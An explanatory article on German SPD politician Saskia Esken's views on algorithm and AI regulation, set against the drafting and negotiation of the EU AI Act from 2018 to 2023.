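# Saskia Esken's positions on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

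## Who Saskia Esken is and what the AI Act does

Saskia Esken (born 28 August 1961 in Stuttgart) is a German politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD). She worked as a software developer in the early 1990s, has sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 2013, and co-led her party from December 2019 to June 2025. While she was co-leader, the European Union wrote the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Her software background and the timing of her leadership give her views on AI rules some interest, but they are easy to confuse with those of others in the SPD, because ministers, members of parliament and party congresses all take positions in the party's name.

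### Career and offices

Esken studied German and politics at the University of Stuttgart for four semesters, left without a degree, and then worked for a while as a street musician, waitress and parcel courier. According to an early CV on the website of SPD Kreis Calw, her district party in the northern Black Forest, she later qualified as a state-certified computer scientist at the Akademie für Datenverarbeitung in Böblingen. Biographies date this vocational certificate to 1990, but Esken herself dates it to 1991. She then developed software for three or four years, until her first child was born in 1994, before most Germans had internet access.

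She had joined the SPD in 1990 but came to politics through schools, as deputy chair of the state parents' council of Baden-Württemberg from 2012 to 2014. After entering the Bundestag in 2013, she sat on the Committee on the Digital Agenda until 2019, on the education and research committee until 2017, and on the Committee on Internal Affairs in 2018 and 2019. She was also the SPD parliamentary group's rapporteur for data protection, IT security, digital education and online public services, which meant following these subjects for the party's members of the Bundestag and preparing their position. Esken joined the digital policy working group in the coalition talks after the 2017 election. She also took a seat on the advisory board of the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, and published a chapter on algorithms.

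In 2019 the SPD let its members choose a pair of leaders. Esken and Norbert Walter-Borjans, a former finance minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, ran from the left of the party. In the November run-off they beat Klara Geywitz and Olaf Scholz, then federal finance minister, with about 53 percent of the vote. A party congress confirmed them on 6 December 2019. Two years later Lars Klingbeil replaced Walter-Borjans as co-leader, and Scholz became chancellor.

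Her formal role in digital legislation shrank as she rose in rank. The SPD-Landesgruppe Baden-Württemberg's *Ausschussbesetzung in der 20. Wahlperiode*, which covers the committee seats of the state's SPD members in the 2021 to 2025 parliamentary term, lists her under Digital Affairs and Legal Affairs, apparently as a deputy member of both. Her colleagues Parsa Marvi and Robin Mesarosch held full seats on Digital Affairs. Deputies can attend and stand in for absent colleagues, but full members normally do the detailed work on a bill. Most of the negotiation of the AI Act in the Council, the EU chamber of national governments, took place during that term.

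The SPD won 16.4 percent in the election of February 2025, its worst result in any Bundestag election. By March, people in the party were calling for Esken to go. In May she learned that she would not get a ministry in the new government with the conservative CDU/CSU, and she announced that she would not stand again as leader. Bärbel Bas succeeded her on 27 June 2025. Bas's departure on 12 October 2026 left the party short of candidates, according to *Die SPD hat jetzt die Qual der knappen Auswahl* (Huld, 2026), published the next day. The party will hold elections for its entire leadership in mid-January 2027, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *SPD-Parteitag mit Vorsitzwahl Mitte Januar* (2026).

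Esken remains a member of the Bundestag. In July 2026 the SPD's local branch in Calw made her its chair, which the Stuttgarter Zeitung reported under the playful headline *Saskia Esken ist wieder SPD-Chefin*. The Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll der 1. Sitzung* (2025) lists her as chair of the Committee on Education, Family, Seniors, Women and Youth. It records the first meeting of the committee's subcommittee on children, on 10 July 2025, which she opened with remarks on children's rights and the after-effects of the pandemic. It was the family minister, Karin Prien of the CDU, and the subcommittee's first chair, Michael Hose of the CDU/CSU group, who brought up age limits on social media.

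The committee has 38 members and covers schools, families and equality, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss für Bildung, Familie, Senioren, Frauen und Jugend* (2025). A separate committee handles digital affairs, but AI still comes up in this one through education. The education committee scheduled a public expert session for 7 October 2026 on AI in vocational training and career guidance, according to the Bundestag's *Öffentliches Fachgespräch zum Thema „Was soll ich werden, ChatGPT?“* (2026). The committee's choice of topic is not evidence of its chair's opinion, and a chair's main job is to run the meetings.

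### Who speaks for the SPD, and who speaks for Germany

The two party leaders head the party organisation, speak for it in public, and answer to a congress of delegates. The congress's resolutions are the party's official policy, but they do not oblige ministers to act. They also cannot dictate how members of parliament vote, because the German constitution leaves members free of instructions.

The SPD parliamentary group has its own chair (Rolf Mützenich for most of Esken's time as leader) and its own spokespeople for each field. Its specialists usually draft the positions it publishes on AI. Esken belonged to the group throughout, but its digital policy spokesperson's statements are not hers.

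SPD ministers speak for the federal government within their own departments. From December 2021 to November 2024, that government was the traffic-light coalition of the SPD, the liberal FDP and the Greens. The SPD held the chancellery and the interior ministry, but neither of the two ministries responsible for the AI Act. Those were the economics ministry under Robert Habeck, a Green, and the justice ministry under Marco Buschmann of the FDP.

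A party leader without a ministry had no seat at any stage of the negotiations on the AI Act. In the EU, the Commission drafts a bill. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council each settle on their own version, and negotiators from the two bodies then work out a common text with the Commission's help. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates on its behalf, and Spain did so in the decisive months of 2023. Officials in Berlin sent instructions and objections, and German diplomats argued for them in the Council's preparatory meetings.

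Esken had other ways to influence the German position. She helped negotiate the 2021 coalition agreement and signed it. Such agreements set out what the government will support in Brussels. She also sat on the coalition committee, where the heads of the governing parties settle disputes that ministries cannot resolve. If German ministries cannot agree on an EU law, Germany abstains in the Council, a habit diplomats call the "German vote". The Council adopts most laws by qualified majority, meaning at least 55 percent of member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. A coalition partner that holds out can therefore deprive a bill of the support of the EU's most populous country, even if that partner has no responsibility for the bill.

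Coalition committees do not publish minutes of who argued for what, so there is little record of this sort of influence. As a member of the committee, Esken could have pressed a point about the AI Act, but her membership does not show that she did.

Esken's earlier record contains one clear disagreement with a government that included her party. In March 2019 she opposed the EU's copyright directive and its Article 13, which made large platforms liable for what users upload. Critics expected the article to lead to automatic filters. Germany, governed by a coalition of the CDU/CSU and her party, the SPD, voted for the directive in the Council the following month.

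### The risk tiers of the AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without first being written into national law. It covers AI systems, which it defines as software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It does not cover programs that only execute rules written entirely by people. This makes its scope narrower than that of the older German debate about "algorithms", and narrower than automated decision-making, which covers any decision about people that software prepares or takes. For example, a lender's software can reject a loan application using a fixed points table without being AI in the legal sense. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, limits such decisions whatever the technology, if software alone takes them and they significantly affect the person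 concerned.

The Act takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The rules depend mostly on what a system is used for, so the same image recognition technique can be subject to almost no duties in a photo album and heavy ones in a border control system.

The Act's highest risk category covers uses of AI that it bans outright. One is social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people over time by their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A company that breaches a ban faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

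High-risk systems, the tier below the banned ones, can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Act permits them only under set duties. Some are safety parts of products that already need outside inspection, such as certain medical devices. Others are used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, including education, hiring, policing and access to essential services. One example is software that assesses a person's creditworthiness. Its developer must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, check that the training data are suitable, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and design the system so that a human can oversee it and step in. Before selling the system, the developer must also assess whether it meets these requirements and register it in an EU database. A bank that uses the system must assign competent staff to supervise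 it and assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. If the bank turns down an applicant based on the system's output, the applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

A developer can exempt a system in a listed area by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task, and must document that judgement. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles individuals, so credit scoring cannot use it.

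A lighter set of duties concerns transparency. Developers must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk ones.

The Act adds almost no requirements for other AI systems. The usual example is a spam filter, whose maker still has to obey data protection and consumer law.

### General-purpose AI models

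A scheme that regulates AI by its purpose is hard to apply to a product with no fixed purpose. This became clear with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a year and a half after the Commission's proposal. The final law therefore contains separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and built into many products. In 2023 many people called them foundation models. The model is the trained network underneath an application such as ChatGPT, and other companies can also build it into a tutoring program or a hiring tool.

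The company that supplies the model must keep technical documentation, tell the companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which could do harm on a large scale because of their capabilities or reach. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. The supplier can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk. Suppliers of such models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents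 and protect the models against theft. The Commission enforces the model rules through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The main dispute in late 2023, in which Germany took part, was over whether the law should bind these models at all.

### Remote biometric identification

Biometric data are measurements of the body or of behaviour, such as the geometry of a face or a way of walking. Remote biometric identification compares them with a database of many people to find out who someone is, usually from a distance and without that person's active involvement. Unlocking a phone with one's face is different because the phone compares one face with one stored template, and the owner takes part knowingly.

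Identification is live when a system captures biometric data, compares it and returns a result without significant delay, as when cameras in a railway station check every passer-by against a list of wanted people. It still counts as live if the system waits a minute before running the comparison, because the definition includes short delays to prevent evasion. Identification is retrospective when the comparison comes later, as when police search a photograph database for a face from last week's surveillance footage.

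The Act bans police from using live biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with exceptions, and treats retrospective identification as high-risk. A politician who rejects "facial recognition in public spaces" may mean only live identification or both kinds, and the two positions lead to quite different laws.

### From proposal to law

The legislative process took a little over three years. Angela Merkel's coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD governed Germany when the Commission published its draft, and the traffic-light coalition was in office for every later step in the table. Esken was SPD co-leader throughout.

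| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its negotiating position |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its own position |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators for Parliament and Council reach a political agreement |
| 2 February 2024 | The ambassadors of all 27 member states, Germany's included, endorse the text |
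| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the law by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives final approval |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act in its Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

After the AI Act entered into force, its rules began to apply in stages. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, in the last months of Esken's leadership, and the duties for general-purpose AI models followed on 2 August 2025, five weeks after she left the post. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the remaining rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a later date for high-risk systems.

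## Her early case for regulating algorithms

Esken gives the fullest account of her views in "Algorithmen: Eine (Gestaltungs-)Aufgabe für Politik?" (roughly, "Algorithms: a task for politics to shape?"). The eleven-page chapter appeared in *(Un)berechenbar?* (2018), a collection on automation in government and society published by the Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a research centre in Berlin. Esken was then deputy digital policy spokesperson of the SPD parliamentary group. She cites the coalition agreement of 7 February 2018 and describes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as due in May, so she must have finished the text between those dates.

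### The argument of the 2018 chapter

Esken never defines an algorithm but gives Google's search, junk mail filters, route planning and credit checks as examples. In each, software fed with large amounts of data prepares or makes a decision. Her subject is therefore automated decision-making in general, not only AI.

She starts with search engines and social networks, which sort the news and so influence what people think. Facebook had just announced that it would rank posts from friends above posts from official pages. People were debating whether this was sensible, but Esken thought the main problem was that nobody outside the company knew how the ranking worked.

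Her second case is health insurance, where some German insurers were experimenting with discounts for customers who shared their health data. Esken accepts that such data can be valuable to researchers and patients' doctors, but she expects insurers' discounts for some customers to turn into pressure on everyone to share it. People with pre-existing conditions would have to choose between paying more and revealing information that might raise their premiums, or reduce or end their cover. She calls this the end of the solidarity principle, by which the healthy help to pay for the sick.

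She also discusses the state's use of algorithms. The German foreign office was working on software to detect crises early, using data from sensors, cameras, weather stations, mobile networks and social media. Others were trying to predict epidemics and crime in a similar way. Esken sees real benefits in such systems, but also a risk of unequal treatment and discrimination.

Esken is firmest about the state. She argues that where public bodies use algorithms to make decisions, citizens and oversight bodies may demand "maximale Transparenz" (maximum transparency). She is more tentative about companies and mostly asks questions. She leaves open whether consumers need a legal right to see the source code and whether it would help, and whether a public authority should inspect algorithms or a civil society organisation could do so on the state's behalf.

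Esken argues that the quality of an algorithm's decision depends less on the programming than on the structure and quality of the data, which people wrongly assume to be neutral. She therefore wants any transparency duty to include disclosure of the datasets and an independent check for bias. She also says the data must be up to date, complete or representative, properly classified, and used in a context where they make sense.

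Esken writes that constitutional rights and the ban on discrimination apply to algorithms as they do to everything else. She says an algorithm discriminates either because someone programmed it that way or because it learns from discriminatory data, "nämlich aus der Realität" (namely from reality). She wants to know whether a human makes the final decision, but she does not treat human involvement as a solution, because people also decide by unclear criteria and from partial experience.

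In the chapter, Esken says that lawmakers must look at each sector and each use separately, and that regulation may have to limit where algorithms are used, because even full transparency might not prevent harm. She does not propose different rules for different levels of risk, or name any use she would ban.

Her concrete plans come from her party and the coalition. The SPD's 2017 election programme had promised an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the inspection bodies that test German cars. It would let supervisory authorities check, on reasonable suspicion, whether an insurer's algorithm discriminates or an AI system draws false conclusions. The coalition agreement provided for a data ethics commission, and Esken added that the SPD would welcome a parliamentary inquiry. The government set up the commission, and its October 2019 report proposed five risk levels for algorithmic systems, with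 a ban at the highest. Germany therefore had a risk-based proposal before Brussels made one, but it came from the data ethics commission rather than Esken's chapter.

### Credit scoring

Esken's best example is Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau. Banks, phone companies and retailers use its scores to judge whether a customer is likely to pay. Esken says the score determines whether people get a loan or a contract and on what terms, but they know nothing about the algorithm and far too little about where the data comes from and how good it is.

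Esken does not list the data the Schufa holds. Its partners report accounts, credit cards, loans and unpaid bills, and it adds entries from public debtor registers. It does not store income or assets. The Schufa kept its formula secret, arguing that people who knew it could manipulate their scores, and only the data protection commissioners had access to it. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice upheld this secrecy, ruling that consumers can find out which data the Schufa holds on them, but not how it weights that data.

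Suppose a credit bureau builds its score from ten years of past loans. People who had moved often defaulted somewhat more, partly because banks had offered many of them only expensive loans, so the formula deducts points for each recent move. A nurse who has moved three times for work and never missed a payment then scores lower than a colleague who stayed put. If immigrants move more often than other people, the deduction also lowers their scores more on average, even though the records contain nothing about origin. This is an example of the second of Esken's two routes to discrimination, because the formula picked up a bias from past lending that nobody programmed into it.

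Esken's remedies would only partly help the nurse. Publishing the formula would show the nurse how many points she lost for the moves, but not whether the deduction was fair. She would learn even less with a trained model, because the source code mostly describes how the training works, while the model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that the training produced. This is a standard objection to demands for open code, and Esken partly concedes it when she asks whether a right to the code would serve its purpose.

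An independent check of the data would reveal more. A reviewer could compare people who had paid similar interest rates and might find that moving house predicts very little once the rate is taken into account. The reviewer could also find debts that a customer paid long ago. But to test for discrimination against a group, the reviewer has to know who belongs to it, and a bureau that does not record origin cannot provide that information. Esken does not discuss this practical limit.

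A bank employee could overrule the score, but an employee who sees only a number has little reason to. Lawmakers could also forbid the use of certain data. German law already had one such rule, which banned scores based on addresses alone, and Esken proposes no others.

The remaining option is the Algorithmen-TÜV, in which an authority with access to the system could run thousands of test cases through it and see who loses points. Unlike a car inspection, which happens at fixed intervals, this one would begin only on suspicion, and the nurse can hardly suspect a formula she has never seen. Esken mentions one way around this, a project called OpenSchufa. Two non-governmental organisations, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation, had asked people to donate the information the Schufa held on them so that journalists could reconstruct how the score works. Esken looked forward to the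 results and urged politicians to take them seriously.

### Did data protection law already cover this?

Article 22 of the GDPR limits automated decisions. Even where the law permits such a decision, the people affected can usually state their case, contest the result and demand that a human step in. A sceptic could therefore have argued in 2018 that the GDPR had already solved the problem Esken raised.

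Esken replies that these rights apply only when the whole decision is automatic. In scoring, the algorithm prepares the decision but a person at the bank formally makes it, so the rights do not apply. She adds that the GDPR does not require algorithms to be transparent or subject to control, and only requires companies to disclose that they use them.

The last point is overstated. For decisions under Article 22, companies must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. But if Article 22 does not cover scoring, this duty does not clearly apply to scoring either, so her conclusion about the Schufa could still have been right.

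The Court of Justice of the EU later read the article more broadly. In December 2023, in a case about a Schufa score, it ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025, in an Austrian case, it added that the person concerned can demand a clear explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. The first ruling rests on much the same observation as Esken's chapter, that the score in practice determines the outcome. The gap she saw in the law was therefore smaller than she thought, at least where lenders rely heavily on scores.

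The objection is weaker against her demand for an independent check of the data. The GDPR gives individuals rights they can use to ask about their own cases, but it does not expressly require anyone to test whether a whole dataset treats groups fairly. Esken also had some hope for the planned ePrivacy Regulation, which was to cover metadata such as a phone's location, but the EU never adopted it.

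### Upload filters

Esken's objection to Article 13 of the EU copyright directive, a year after the chapter, concerned automated filtering. She gave the statement on her website the joking title "Upload-Filter? Ich trinke sowieso nur Espresso" ("Upload filters? I only drink espresso anyway"). Her colleagues made the argument more fully.

An upload filter compares each new file with a database of protected works and blocks matches before anyone sees them. Reto Hilty of the Max-Planck-Institut für Innovation und Wettbewerb (2019) pointed out that users often alter protected material in ways copyright law may allow, such as parody, quotation or satire. Filtering software cannot easily distinguish these uses from infringement. Jens Zimmermann, the SPD group's digital policy spokesperson, warned that the filters endangered free expression in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Upload-Filter gefährden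 die Meinungsfreiheit* (2018). That September the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion (2018) called the filters disproportionate and predicted that they would spread to other kinds of content. Esken was Zimmermann's deputy and signed a press release with him on another subject that December, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Datenschutz und Meinungsfreiheit in Einklang bringen* (2018). She probably shared his reasoning on filters, but the statements cited here came from him and the group.

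The coalition agreement had rejected mandatory filters as disproportionate, and the government's spokesman insisted that the directive did not require them. Then Christian Lange, an SPD state secretary in the justice ministry, conceded that platforms with large amounts of data would probably have to use algorithms (Wieduwilt, 2019, *Bundesregierung rechnet mit Einsatz von Uploadfiltern*). The justice minister, Katarina Barley, also of the SPD, said that she had argued against filters within the government, but she had agreed to the text on its behalf. On Deutschlandfunk radio, Esken attributed Barley's agreement to the chancellor's power to set policy guidelines. This put the responsibility on Angela Merkel and spared Barley, who was running in the European election that spring.

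On 25 March the SPD's digital policy spokespeople from the Bundestag, the state parliaments and the European Parliament met in Mainz and called for deleting Article 13 but keeping the rest of the directive, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Ja zu einem starken Urheberrecht, Nein zu Uploadfiltern* (2019). Three weeks later Germany voted for the whole text, and the group welcomed the vote in a second release with the same headline (2019). It cited a declaration that Barley had demanded, in which the government said it would implement the directive without upload filters. Neither release names Esken. Despite the government's promise, its later bill would have platforms automatically block uploads containing half or more of someone else's work if the rights holder asked, according to the civil liberties organisation GFF.

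In the chapter, Esken had mostly wanted to open algorithms to inspection. That would have done little about filters, which would still block parodies even if everyone could read their code. She opposed this law because of the automation it would bring about, and that is the closest her early record comes to a limit on how algorithms are used.

### Compared with the Commission's 2021 draft

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act three years after the chapter. No known document connects the two, and many people in Europe were making similar demands by then. Still, the draft and the chapter overlap considerably, mainly on data.

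| Point | Esken, 2018 | Commission draft, April 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Decisions that algorithms prepare or take | Software built with listed techniques, including statistical methods |
| Grading | By sector, without risk levels | By risk, from no new duties to a ban |
| Bans | None named | Several, including social scoring by public authorities |
| Credit scoring | Her chief example of secrecy | High-risk, except small providers' systems for their own use |
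| Health insurance | A threat to solidarity | Not on the high-risk list |
| Search results and news feeds | Opaque influence on opinion | Not on the high-risk list |
| Data | Current, complete or representative | Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete |
| Check for bias | Independent | By the developer |
| Source code | Doubts about a consumer's right to it | Access for authorities on a reasoned request |
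| Human role | Matters, but people are biased too | Systems must allow human oversight |

The draft went beyond the chapter in several places. It turned general principles into duties that developers had to meet before selling a high-risk system. It also addressed the difficulty of testing for bias without knowing who belongs to which group, by letting developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

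Esken had asked for more inspection than the draft AI Act required. The draft let developers assess their own compliance for most high-risk systems outside the product safety rules, including credit scoring. Authorities could demand the training data later. Esken wanted someone independent of the developer to check the datasets, although she never said whether this should happen before a system goes into use.

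Esken's starting concern was that citizens and consumers cannot see how decisions about them are made, whereas the Commission's draft gave most of the information to authorities and to the companies that buy the systems. Under the draft, a bank would have received instructions for its credit-scoring software, but an applicant it turned down would have had no right to an explanation. Parliament and the Council added that right during the negotiations.

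## The AI Act negotiations and generative AI, 2021 to 2024

The SPD parliamentary group announced twelve points on the AI Act on 18 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT went online. The Commission's draft was then 21 months old, and the Council had agreed on its own version six weeks earlier with Germany's support. The European Parliament was still working on its position.

### The parliamentary group's twelve points

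The announcement, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), is a one-page press release that doesn't list all the points. The group's two rapporteurs for the Act, Parsa Marvi and Armand Zorn, gave the main ones. Marvi named three red lines and warned that negotiators were weakening the draft, especially its definition of AI and its rules for high-risk systems. The Council had narrowed the definition, so the law might not cover simpler statistical software. Zorn wanted more protection for employees and consumers, and thought the Council's version, which the SPD-led German government had supported, urgently needed improvement.

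The group got only part of what it wanted:

| Demand, January 2023 | Final AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| No social scoring | Banned |
| No emotion recognition (software that infers feelings from a face or voice) | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| No biometric recognition in public places | Limits on police use, with exceptions |
| A broad definition of AI | Excludes programs that only execute rules written by people |
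| More high-risk uses | Some additions, such as pricing in health insurance |
| Independent checks | Developers still assess most high-risk systems themselves |
| Labels for AI content | Required for deepfakes and some other content |

Neither rapporteur mentioned Esken. The demands for independent checks and a broad scope resemble her 2018 chapter, but consumer and digital rights groups across Europe made similar demands, so the resemblance is weak evidence that she contributed to the twelve points.

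### The party paper of May 2023

Four months later the SPD party organisation published its own paper, *Sozialdemokratische Digitalpolitik* (2023). It is 28 pages long and covers topics from broadband to patient records. It lists no authors and no party body that adopted it. Its lines are numbered up to 696. German parties usually number the lines of a draft so that members can propose amendments, so the paper may have been a text for debate.

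The paper does not name Esken either. She may well have worked on it as co-leader, but so may Lars Klingbeil, who was the parliamentary group's digital policy spokesman before he led the party. The paper is evidence of what the SPD wanted, but quoting it as Esken's own view would be a mistake.

The SPD called for risk-based regulation of AI and effective supervision. It worried most that a few companies would come to dominate generative AI, as had happened with search engines and social networks. It described the mystery around ChatGPT as artificially created and saw the excitement as a sign of large technology companies' commercial interests. As part of its response, the party wanted to use public money to support language models for particular fields, such as health, education and the environment, and to put them under democratic control.

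The party called transparency and freedom from discrimination the "oberste Gebote" (highest requirements) for developing and using AI models. It did not say whether the law should impose these requirements on the companies that build the models or whether a voluntary commitment would be enough, the question that divided Germany and the European Parliament six months later. The paper mentioned the AI Act only once, in a list of EU digital laws.

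Under the English slogan "Human in Command", the SPD also demanded that a competent person make the final decision wherever AI affects someone's chances in life. Esken had been more sceptical in 2018, when she pointed out that people also decide by unclear criteria. The party partly addressed her doubt by asking for people competent and independent enough to overrule the machine, but it did not explain how an overworked official or bank employee would gain that competence and independence.

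Other demands concerned particular fields:

- In schools, the party compared the effect of language models such as ChatGPT to that of the printing press. It wanted teachers to learn how to use generative AI sensibly and to teach pupils to be critical of it, and it wanted computer science as a compulsory subject in every type of school.
- At work, it wanted to strengthen employees' rights to a say when companies introduce AI, and a separate law on employee data.
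- In medicine, it wanted to promote generative AI, provided that people can follow how the algorithms work and that the data do not put certain groups at a disadvantage.
- Online platforms were to take action against disinformation and deepfakes.

The paper does not deal with copyright, and its chapter on AI names no use that the SPD would ban.

### Esken's own remarks

A conference programme suggests that Esken took up the subject herself. In its *Einladung GustavRadbruchForum 2023* (2023), the ASJ, the SPD's association of lawyers, announced her as keynote speaker on "Politische und soziale Verantwortung im KI-Zeitalter" (political and social responsibility in the age of AI). The organisers scheduled 45 minutes for her speech and questions, before an introductory talk on what AI is and how it works. Marvi was to join a panel later in the day.

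The invitation shows that the organisers planned a speech by Esken, but not that she gave it. The speech's title would suit almost any opinion on AI, and no text of the talk is known, so it is unclear whether she wanted stricter rules for ChatGPT, a different approach in schools or payment for authors whose work trains the models. She may have commented on these matters elsewhere in 2023 and 2024, since party leaders give interviews and post on social media almost daily, but her colleagues' statements do not establish her position.

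The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), the verbatim minutes of the Digital Committee's public hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023, lists Esken among the committee's nine SPD deputy members. The list shows membership, not attendance. Marvi asked every question for the SPD, so Esken did not speak at the hearing and may not have attended. Marvi asked about the disclosure of training data, labels for AI content, training for employees, and the conditions of workers who sort disturbing material for AI companies.

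### Should the law bind the models themselves?

The experts at the hearing set out most of the arguments that governments would use in the autumn. The dispute was over whether companies that build general-purpose AI models should have legal duties of their own. Nobody proposed leaving generative AI without any rules. If a company used such a model to sort job applications, the duties for high-risk systems would apply to the finished product either way.

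Jonas Andrulis, the head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, thought the supplier of a general-purpose model should have as few obligations as possible. He told the committee that nobody holds a computer's manufacturer responsible for the nasty letters people write on it, and that his company could neither foresee nor control what customers did with its models. Andrulis had an obvious interest in the outcome, but he was right that a supplier cannot assess the risks of a hiring tool, a medical assistant or a toy that does not exist yet.

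Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford answered by comparing the model to clay, from which one company makes a vase and another an ashtray. The potter is responsible for the design, and the buyer should not throw the vase at anybody, but if the clay is poisonous, the poison ends up in everything made from it. By poison she meant bias, private data and a lack of explanations, which she considered problems of the technology wherever people use it.

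The comparison points to a weakness in Andrulis's case. Suppose a small firm buys access to a model and builds a hiring tool on it. If the model learned from its training data to rate women's applications lower, the firm may notice the effect in tests, but it cannot inspect the data or retrain the model. A law that puts all the duties on the firm makes it responsible for something only its supplier can examine. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, added that suppliers could foresee more than they admitted. OpenAI had described many of GPT-4's risks, including its tendency to make things up, which in her view made it unsuitable for diagnosing patients.

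The second argument for lighter rules was about competition. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, warned that some compliance costs are the same for every company. Google and Microsoft could easily afford them but small European firms could not, so strict rules might hand the market to the two American companies. Rasmus Rothe, who chaired the German AI association, said investors were already turning to the United States because the rules in Europe were uncertain. When the FDP's Maximilian Funke-Kaiser asked how much compliance would cost, neither Rothe nor Andrulis could give a figure, which Rothe said was because the drafts kept changing.

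Rothe also objected that the law would be out of date within a few years, and suggested private certification bodies, "a TÜV for AI", as a faster alternative. The SPD's 2017 programme had used the same comparison with car inspections, but to describe inspection by public authorities.

Hacker, who had advised the European Parliament, still proposed minimum standards for all models, for instance on training data, but would leave risk management to those who build a particular application. Suppliers and their customers would have to give each other the information needed to comply. Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam suggested another way to spare small companies. She thought the AI Act could distinguish between large and small suppliers, much as the EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on the largest online platforms.

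### The position of Germany, France and Italy

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It wanted every supplier of a general-purpose model to reduce foreseeable risks, check its training data and register the model. Suppliers of generative AI would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted works they had used.

The SPD parliamentary group welcomed this the same day in a second release headed *KI-Verordnung* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2023). Marvi praised Parliament for binding rules that went beyond voluntary commitments and codes of conduct. Zorn urged negotiators not to weaken the text and criticised allowing developers of high-risk systems to certify their own products.

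Germany's parties did not seem far apart that autumn. In a July motion, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), the conservative opposition had asked for changes to the Act but accepted documentation duties for the models, as long as they applied only to very large developers. When the Bundestag debated the motion on 13 October, Marvi spoke of both the benefits of generative AI and the risk of disinformation and discrimination. State secretaries from the Greens and the FDP defended the risk-based approach on the government's behalf, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023).

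In November the German, French and Italian governments opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. In a joint paper they argued that the risk lies in the use of AI and not in the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Suppliers would sign a code of conduct and publish a description of each model's abilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first, but the governments were open to adding some later if companies repeatedly broke the code. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI.

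The three governments' case was weakest on enforcement, because a company could sign the code, ignore an inconvenient part and lose little except its reputation. They could reply that regulators knew too little about such a new technology to write good rules, and that a code is easier to correct than a law. Parliament's negotiators would not accept a text without binding duties, and for some weeks the whole Act was at risk of failing.

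The German position was awkward for the SPD. The Greens ran the economics ministry, but the chancellor was a Social Democrat, and his party's specialists in the Bundestag had praised binding rules five months earlier.

Esken made no known statement on the dispute, so it is unclear whether she backed the government's line, her colleagues' line or neither. She was still a deputy member of the Digital Committee on 15 November, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), and she sat on the coalition committee. That same day, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of the government's budget, and the coalition's leaders spent the following weeks looking for money.

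### The compromise and the SPD group's verdict

Negotiators reached agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, during the SPD congress in Berlin that re-elected Esken as co-leader. The agreement imposed legal duties on all suppliers of general-purpose models, mostly to document and disclose, and stricter duties on suppliers of models with systemic risk. This resembled Helberger's idea of treating the largest suppliers differently, although the law's threshold is based on computing power rather than number of users. The law also kept codes of practice, but in a different role. A supplier can follow a code to show that it meets its duties, but the duties apply whether or not it signs.

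Parliament won on the main point, since the rules are binding and the Commission can fine companies that break them. The three governments partly succeeded in limiting the strict rules to a few very large models. At the time, probably only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini met the threshold, and neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha had a model that large.

Marvi and Zorn gave the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's response to the agreement on 10 December in *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023). They called it a great success and welcomed the stricter rules for models with systemic risk and the end of the voluntary approach, but did not mention that the German government had asked for that approach. They were also pleased that the law did not treat all generative AI as high-risk, which they considered pragmatic, but regretted that it did not completely ban live biometric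 identification.

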